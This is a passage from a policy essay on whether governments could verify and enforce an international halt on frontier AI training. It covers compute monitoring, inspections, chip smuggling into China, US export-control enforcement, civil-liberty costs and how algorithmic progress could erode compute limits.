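For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. By the same arithmetic, a run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need only one or two sites, and inspectors would have to visit roughly 100,000 places a year for the same chance of finding one. Random visits are therefore a good way to catch projects far above the limit, but not those just over it.

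Parshall's estimates also assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data. An American agency could probably trust American utilities, but not figures from the Chinese government if that government were hiding the chips. A government could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

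### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at chips whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

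*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The precedent for surprise inspections is less encouraging. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

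Engineers could build checks into AI chips. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could issue a signed certificate for each job, recording the model, code and data used. Another feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless inspectors regularly renewed its licence, so a smuggled chip would soon become useless.

These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips were computing, but people have often broken similar ones. In 2020, according to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust that American designers had not hidden a back door in the chips.

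Separate devices could avoid some of these problems. Network taps would record samples of the data moving between chips, while power meters would measure how heavily the chips were being used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a way to recognise training from the rhythm of a data centre's power use in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), though they tested it on simulated data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

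Power readings are too imprecise to reveal small violations. If inspectors can account for the work of 10,000 chips only to within 5%, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 500 chips for something else. By MIRI's figures, 500 H100s would reach the treaty's training limit in a little over three weeks.

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a system based on this idea. A developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen intervals on computers they trust and check whether they get nearly the same result. The system also uses records made by the chips and tracks the chip supply chain. Later proposals rely on these methods too.

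Inspectors can detect extensive falsification in a developer's training record by checking a small random sample of its intervals. If a tenth of the intervals are false, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88). If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 18%. A developer might also forge a convincing record of training that never happened, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this. Even an accurate record of one training run doesn't show what the chips did for the rest of the year, so inspectors would need taps or meters as well.

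### People who might talk

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named more than 1,200 to its Gemini models. A treaty could protect and reward whistleblowers. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, whose whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and offering asylum to informants' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions in their answers.

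Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that somebody exposes it that year is 78% with 300 people, but only 14% with 30. A careful government would therefore keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. This will become easier as AI does more of the work of building AI.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations of a halt without the other country's cooperation, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. An agency that did find a secret project might be unable to prove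 it without revealing its sources, and other countries might not take its word.

### What is ready now

The methods that governments could use soonest mostly depend on people, while the more precise ones need years of work:

| Method | Readiness | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Feasible now for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Use chips bought before the treaty |
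| Satellites | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Use small or underground sites |
| Power-grid monitoring | Possible where the data is trustworthy | Falsify the data or generate power off the grid |
| On-site inspection | Ready, but takes a lot of labour | Keep the work somewhere else |
| Checks built into chips | Limited versions exist, but they are not secure enough | Exploit a flaw in the hardware |
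| Taps and meters | Need design, manufacture and installation | Stay within the margin of error |
| Recomputing samples | Needs trusted computers and better tests for forgery | Forge a training record |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Use a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work | Keep the project isolated |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres "within a few years". They would need to install specially made monitoring devices and build a data centre that both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

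A halt that began in 2027 would have to rely at first mainly on inspectors, informants and spies. Governments could also switch off any chips they were unable to monitor, which is much simpler than working out what a running chip is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort, which is partly why they think known data centres are a manageable problem. But switching off more chips would deprive people of more of today's AI services, which might reduce their support for the treaty.

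Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to disguise them. If a government did disguise its sites, they could not rule out that one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s would stay hidden. These figures are uncertain, because the 10,000 figure comes from a single study of satellite images and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

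By MIRI's figures, 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed the treaty's training limit in little more than a day, and in a year they could perform about 300 times the computation it allows. Those chips would be only 1% of the million that might remain unaccounted for. On this evidence, governments could make breaking the treaty risky, but they could not guarantee to one another that nobody was doing it.

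A project might also divide its training among many small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for traffic between these sites, but warns that a skilled cheat might disguise it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) thinks a combination of chip registries, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence could close this loophole.

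### How imperfect checks combine

Several weak checks can be much better than one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time.

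But the methods may not be independent, because whatever defeats one may also defeat the others. A small, well-vetted team is less likely to produce a whistleblower, less likely to contradict itself in interviews and harder for a spy to join. Suppose half of cheats are careless, and each method catches them 80% of the time, while the other half are careful and each method catches them only 20% of the time:

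| | One method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Careless cheat | 80% | 99% |
| Careful cheat | 20% | 49% |
| Average | 50% | 74% |

Each method still catches half of all violations, but the three combined now catch 74% instead of 87.5%. Together, they catch fewer than half of the careful cheaters, who probably include the governments that other countries fear most.

The three methods must also be able to catch the same violation. If two of them monitor known data centres and only one looks for hidden ones, a hidden project faces a 50% risk of discovery, not 87.5%. But some methods strengthen others. A government that wanted to tamper with the chips' built-in checks would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it.

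Adding methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods flags an innocent country 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. Inspectors would need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone treated it as proof.

How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard rule from arms control, under which cheating is worthwhile if:

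chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the chance of detection is 87.5%, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than seven times the penalty. If a careful cheat can reduce that chance to 49%, cheating is worthwhile even when the gain and the penalty are about equal. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might think the gain was far larger than any penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that the less time a secret project needs to gain a decisive lead, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. Eventually the monitoring could cost more than the countries were willing to pay.

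### Research that needs few chips

A lasting halt would have to cover both chips and research into better methods. Carlsmith thinks a government that sincerely wanted to stop this research within its own borders could do so fairly well. A government would find it much harder to be sure that a rival is not secretly funding such research.

The experiments can be small. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, well within the 16 that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. The estimate also put the total computation at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what developers would have to report. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster.

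Small experiments are not enough to produce a frontier model. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually have to test them on a big cluster. Scher would have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This would stop a secret group from testing its ideas in a legal data centre, but not in a hidden one. Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult challenge.

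Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. A law would do much less to deter researchers working secretly for their own government.

AI could make AI research much harder to monitor. Today a secret project needs chips and rare experts, who might reveal it. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a government would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could monitor AI systems in known data centres more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but that would not help them find hidden data centres.

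Carlsmith worries that a surveillance system powerful enough to find every secret research project would itself be frightening. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, because building it would still take so much compute. He is much less confident that this would hold for decades, since small secret advances would have time to add up. The difficulty of verification is therefore a more serious objection to MIRI's proposed halt, which might have to last decades, than to a short pause.

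### Approving safe work without giving away secrets

Unless a halt is meant to be permanent, somebody will have to decide when developers can safely take the next step. Within one country, a company could show its plans to a regulator that did not compete with it and would keep its secrets. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. An international body judging whether an American model was safe might have staff who were Chinese or secretly working for China. American officials would expect anything they showed the body to reach Beijing, where it might speed up a secret project.

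MIRI's treaty would face this problem from the start, because American and Chinese inspectors would both review medium-sized training runs. Baker and colleagues describe a computing cluster, guarded by both sides, that could help. The developer would control what information left the building, while the inspectors would make sure the computers actually ran the agreed tests and would learn only whether the model had passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried related technology in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets.

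This would work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a training run had exceeded a limit. Nobody knows how to make a reliable pass-or-fail test for whether a new model is safe. Experts might have to study how the developer trained the model and argue about what its behaviour meant, and the developer would want to keep those details secret.

Governments could avoid the problem by approving nothing, but Carlsmith objects that this would also rule out much of the safety research that the pause was meant to allow. They could instead make developers share their methods openly, as in Plan A. The leading country would then give up much of its advantage and be worse off if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith expects that country's security officials to resist, though they would see less to lose if they already believed their rival was stealing most of the secrets.

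## Whether governments could enforce a halt

To enforce a halt, a government would have to find forbidden training runs, switch off the chips, and punish their owners heavily enough to deter others. This takes both the will to act and state capacity, which is a government's practical ability to carry out and enforce its decisions. A government can have either without the other. For example, a president who wanted a halt might lack the inspectors to impose one.

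To enforce a halt at home, a government would need a law that lets officials forbid training, a register of chips and their owners, staff who understand AI development, courts that can act before a training run finishes, and penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. The United States has little of this today. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but no federal law limits how much compute a company can use for domestic training. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

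The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make American companies slow down with almost no further preparation. In the simplest version, it would order them to use all their chips to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the companies complied, though interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. This plan deals with a few famous companies that have a lot to lose, but chip smugglers are harder to control.

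### How many chips leaked

The export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 are the best available test of America's ability to enforce a halt. They cover the same hardware that a halt would have to control, and the buyers are determined. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

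Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to other countries, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a total of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI borrowed part of its second method from CNAS, so the CNAS estimate supports Epoch AI's less strongly than it seems to.

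Two cases account for nearly 90% of the chips in the first count. Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. This concentration may mean that most smuggling runs through a few big schemes that police can break up, or that investigators rarely notice the small ones.

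Despite the leaks, the controls have kept China short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. The smuggled chips would add about three percentage points. That may be good enough for a policy meant to keep a rival behind, but a halt would have to meet a much higher standard. In 2024 one Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. If these were H100s, MIRI's figures imply the following training times:

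| Chips in one place | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7 weeks | 13 years |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 141,000 (everything in the Supermicro case) | 2 hours | 8 days |

One ordinary black-market purchase would be enough to break MIRI's treaty within two months. If governments wanted only to prevent training runs a hundred times larger, they could tolerate many small leaks and focus on stopping anyone from gathering thousands of chips.

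### Who was chasing the smugglers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls. In July, its head told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle and were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for more than twice as many people:

| Enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
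| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The unit's staff enforce all American export controls, not just those on chips. Its annual budget would buy about 4,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The administration requested $303 million for the whole bureau in 2026 (Axios, 2025), but the bureau's actual budget for the year is $235 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Kessler also pointed out that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent settlement, with the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials, was $252 million, less than 1% of the company's annual revenue.

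Prosecutors have had some success too. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged since November 2025, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case a front company bought the hardware, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would cost around $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case, so the chips in these four cases are worth less than a tenth of that total. The comparison is rough, because some of the shipments may have happened in 2026.

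The penalty needed to deter smuggling depends on how often officials catch smugglers. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggled compute. Under the arms-control rule that Parshall uses, smuggling at that detection rate stops being profitable only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. The penalty must be more than nine times the gain if they detect only 10%, but just over a quarter of the gain is enough if they detect 80%. Better detection can therefore deter smuggling as much as enormous fines, and prison may deter individuals more than either.

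Speed would matter more in a halt than it does in smuggling cases. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers from the Supermicro scheme reached China in April and May 2025, and the indictment came long after officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company. A developer could finish a forbidden training run before an indictment came. Officials would therefore need the power to shut down a data centre first and argue the case in court afterwards, just as they held the shipments before the indictment.

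### Chips that Chinese companies used abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use restricted chips without smuggling them. American rules mostly governed where the chips went, so the company could rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them Chinese-made or rented abroad.

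A related gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of Biden's presidency. For the next year, exporters could read the remaining rules differently from the officials enforcing them. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may then have used foreign subsidiaries to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that sales to such subsidiaries still needed a licence, as they had since before the Diffusion Rule.

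The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or a few other countries. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can still rent around 760 of them. Officials will count linked data centres together, making it harder to avoid the limit by splitting the work. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

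By MIRI's figures, 760 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, so the rule would need a much lower limit to support a strict halt. The rule also depends on exporters knowing who will use the chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem", because cloud companies' customers are not his own. He also admitted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, though he said Nvidia had complied with the law.

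The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the bureau has to enforce but did not draft.

In early December, Congress was preparing to go further by adding three measures to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the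 Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would create part of the chip register that a halt would need, but only for chips that leave the United States. Nvidia has said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report where the chips are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that some customers and countries might refuse.

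### Half-hearted or hopeless

An optimist can argue that the United States never tried very hard. It banned sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's most senior Democrat, complained that the bureau had added no companies to its foreign blacklist since October 2025, reportedly after refusing to list more than 100 that officials had flagged as security risks. The bureau had also suspended a rule against evading the blacklist through partly owned subsidiaries. A government that feared extinction could easily afford ten times as many inspectors and would have no reason to grant exceptions.

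Stopping research at home is also easier than stopping smugglers abroad. A frontier developer needs a huge electricity supply, thousands of staff and a bank account, and it cannot dissolve itself and reopen under another name as a shell company can. Carlsmith is more optimistic about regulation within a country than between countries, partly because solving coordination problems among private companies is one of the basic jobs of a state. Governments already make airlines and nuclear plants prove they are safe, and Carlsmith thinks it would be reasonable to ask at least as much of a company that might kill everyone.

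Pessimists draw on the same record. Both parties wanted to keep the best chips from China, but around a third of China's compute got in anyway. A halt would make unmonitored chips scarcer and more valuable, so smugglers would earn more. It would also threaten far more powerful interests. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier version of his chip bill, and a halt would give every AI company a reason to do the same. Pessimists see the half-hearted enforcement as evidence that governments lose interest, run short of staff and make exceptions for friends, and they see little reason to expect anything different in the tenth year of a halt.

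The record supports the optimists about the largest projects and the pessimists about small ones. If Congress passed the necessary law, American officials could probably stop Anthropic or OpenAI from openly training a frontier model, since the companies are easy to locate and fine. But nothing in the history of the chip controls suggests that officials could find every hidden cluster of a few hundred chips.

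### China and the countries in between

Beijing has more direct control over its companies than Washington does, as it showed when it stopped Ant Group's share sale. The black market in American chips does not show otherwise, because selling them is legal in China. Dealers advertised openly, and Chinese police had no reason to stop them. If China joined a halt, smugglers would face police at both ends of the route.

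China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a better test, because mines, like AI data centres, are buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The government ordered the mines to close in 2021, and researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing within a few months. By September it was back to about a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Some may have hidden their location all along, which would make both the fall and the recovery look larger than they were. Even so, China seems to have been able to close an industry quickly but not to keep all of it closed. It might try harder to suppress AI than Bitcoin, though local officials would still want the investment and tax revenue.

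Countries that host data centres for others would have to do much of the daily work of enforcing a halt. Malaysia, for example, would need to license its data centres, check their customers and search outgoing shipments. It is far from doing so. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

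The United States can press these countries by withholding chips, but it cannot run their customs services with 25 officials abroad. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the monitoring early on. Its proposed treaty would allow inspections at 24 hours' notice given credible evidence of cheating, and a country wanting to leave would first have to spend a year helping to disable its large clusters. Governments that want their own AI industry might see this as two superpowers dividing the technology between them. Beijing already objects to American controls that reach into other countries. When Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

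### The cost to liberty

Some people who accept that governments could enforce a halt fear what enforcing it would turn those governments into. The danger depends on what officials would have to monitor. A register of large computing clusters would intrude on most people less than car registration does. A ban on research is more worrying. For example, MIRI's proposed treaty would make it illegal to publish or teach certain ideas, and member governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to countries outside the agreement.

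American law makes it difficult to ban publication. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. The court order delayed the article but could not keep the information secret, even though federal law already treated nuclear weapons design as secret and almost nobody had a commercial use for it.

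Enforcement could also give a few people too much power. Carlsmith doubts that a global body with a state-like monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI. Within a country, an official who approves each new model could favour companies that support the president. The AI Futures Project sees this as a weakness of rules based on judgements about safety. A fixed limit on research compute applies equally to every frontier company, so it is harder to use against one the government dislikes. The most careful way to judge risk, reviewing each model, may therefore also be the easiest to abuse. Courts, published decisions and expiry dates would help prevent abuse, but some of them would also slow officials down in an emergency.

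People who say that governments "cannot" enforce a halt sometimes mean that they would not accept the measures it would require. For example, a critic might say enforcement is impossible because police would have to search offices without warning and read researchers' messages. Police could do both, so her objection is that a free country should not. Evidence about smuggling or inspectors' budgets will not change her mind, but evidence about the danger of AI might. If she would accept the searches to prevent a 50% chance of extinction but not a 1% chance, she disagrees with supporters of a halt about the risk, not about what governments are able to do.

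Carlsmith complains that people who oppose restraint while admitting that survival might require it are in effect saying "our plan is to die". But he also accepts that the available forms of restraint could be bad enough to reject even if a significant risk from AI remained. Restraint would require more intrusive enforcement if dangerous models needed less hardware. A society could inspect data centres worth half a million dollars or more and remain fairly free, but not if it had to inspect every home with a powerful gaming computer.

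## Whether better algorithms would outrun limits on chips

Inspectors would have reason to search homes for gaming computers only if a gaming computer could train a dangerous model. None can today, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If they continued during a halt, a limit on chips that was strict at first might do little to prevent the training of dangerous models ten years later.

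According to *The Closing Window*, governments would have to keep lowering the legal limit on training, and a secret project might eventually need too few chips for inspectors to notice. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leading developer stops at today's level while a rival with less compute keeps improving its methods. Let f be the rival's compute as a fraction of the leader's, and let h be the number of months in which better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. The rival catches up after:

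h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) months

A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute has to wait for the compute requirement to halve twice. With a tenth, it has to wait for 3.3 halvings, and with a hundredth, 6.6.

The usual starting point for h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models released between 2012 and 2023. Their best estimate was eight months, with a range of 5 to 14:

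| h | Rival with 10% of the compute | Rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (if AI automated the research) | 7 months | 13 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Each further tenfold cut in a rival's compute adds the same delay, so better algorithms eventually overcome even a very strict limit. If h is eight months, governments would have to lower MIRI's limit from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>22</sup> within about four and a half years just to stop the permitted models from improving.

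The formula gives the time a rival needs to match the leader, not to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but if it took ten times as much as the leader has used, the rival would need another 27 months.

The two-month row assumes that AI systems take over AI research and methods improve four times as fast. That is probably too pessimistic, because small projects would likely improve their methods more slowly. AI systems doing research need chips to run, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many of them.

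### How fast methods are improving

Several estimates are close to the eight-month figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply halving times of six to eight months, including a guess Amodei made in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar result by taking the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, removing the part that growing compute would explain, and attributing the rest to better methods.

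Other estimates are much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked at how much less compute successive models used to reach the same score. The annual reductions ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered only the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range:

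| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h | Rival with 10% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 5 to 12 months | 15 to 40 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 7 months | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (median) | About 10 times | 4 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | About 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

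The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and his colleagues measured how well models predict text after pretraining, which leaves out later stages of training that have become much more important. MIRI measured how little compute a follower needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, and followers can copy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's analysis thinks 60 is too high for this kind of catching up and 3 is too low.

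MIRI's faster rate may be right while a rival is still behind the frozen leader. Once the rival catches up, it has nobody left to copy, so a slower rate should apply.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, a ban on research would have to cover data preparation, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary work than designing a new kind of model is.

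### Whether small projects gain as much

The formula assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by swapping the components of a small modern model for older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total. They estimated from other research that the remaining improvements reduced it by less than another factor of ten. Ho and his colleagues had estimated a total reduction of 22,000 times over the same period.

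To explain the difference, they trained old and new designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400. Most of that reduction came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

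The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. A small error in the measured trend would therefore change the result a great deal. They also did not test better data or the newer methods that teach models to reason. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect of scale in their own data and judged it negligible. The modest savings in small models are more solid, because many of them were measured directly.

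Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Gundlach's work as showing gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute would need 68 months to catch up at the slower rate and 30 months at the faster one. Hidden projects would not necessarily be limited to the slower rate, because even the smallest cluster that MIRI would monitor, 16 H100s, is large enough to benefit from the big improvements of the past. By MIRI's figures, that cluster could supply about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, which is roughly the compute budget that Gundlach and his colleagues used for 2023.

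### Why progress might slow during a halt

A small project might use existing methods well and still struggle to invent new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that never reached a product, and only 10% to final training runs. Closing the big clusters would therefore take away most of the compute researchers use to test ideas.

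Scher's evidence that about half of the new methods in two models took fewer than eight H100s to develop seems to contradict this, but both could be right because a company also pays for the ideas that fail and for testing the promising ones at scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without a large cluster might discard them. Gundlach's team thinks limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms.

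Past progress also relied on rapidly growing effort. Cunningham and his colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year, while methods became about three times as efficient. They use a standard economic model of research in which ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the simplest version that fits their figures, each unit of research effort adds the same amount to efficiency. If effort stopped growing, efficiency after t years, starting from 1, would be:

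1 + 1.1t

Another version also fits. In that one, extra effort speeds up progress less, but ideas run out more slowly. The time needed to improve efficiency depends heavily on which version is right:

| Research effort | Ten times as efficient | A hundred times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Stays level, slower version | 8 years | 90 years |
| Stays level, faster version | 4 years | 16 years |

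Scher guessed that a ban might cut research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At 10%, a tenfold gain would take about 12 years in the faster version and 82 in the slower one. These calculations rest on a few rough growth rates, so they are not reliable forecasts, but they give good reason to doubt that an h measured during a boom would still apply during a halt.

AI could make up for the missing researchers. Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to reach 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, and they think it has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

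According to a summary by Globaia, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck over the next year in algorithms, compute or data. But Anthropic's supply of chips is growing, so the finding is weak evidence about a secret project that could not buy more chips.

A lucky discovery could also upset any steady trend. If most past gains at large scale came from two changes, the next such change might come in the first month of a halt or only after ten years without one.

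### How closely followers trail the leaders

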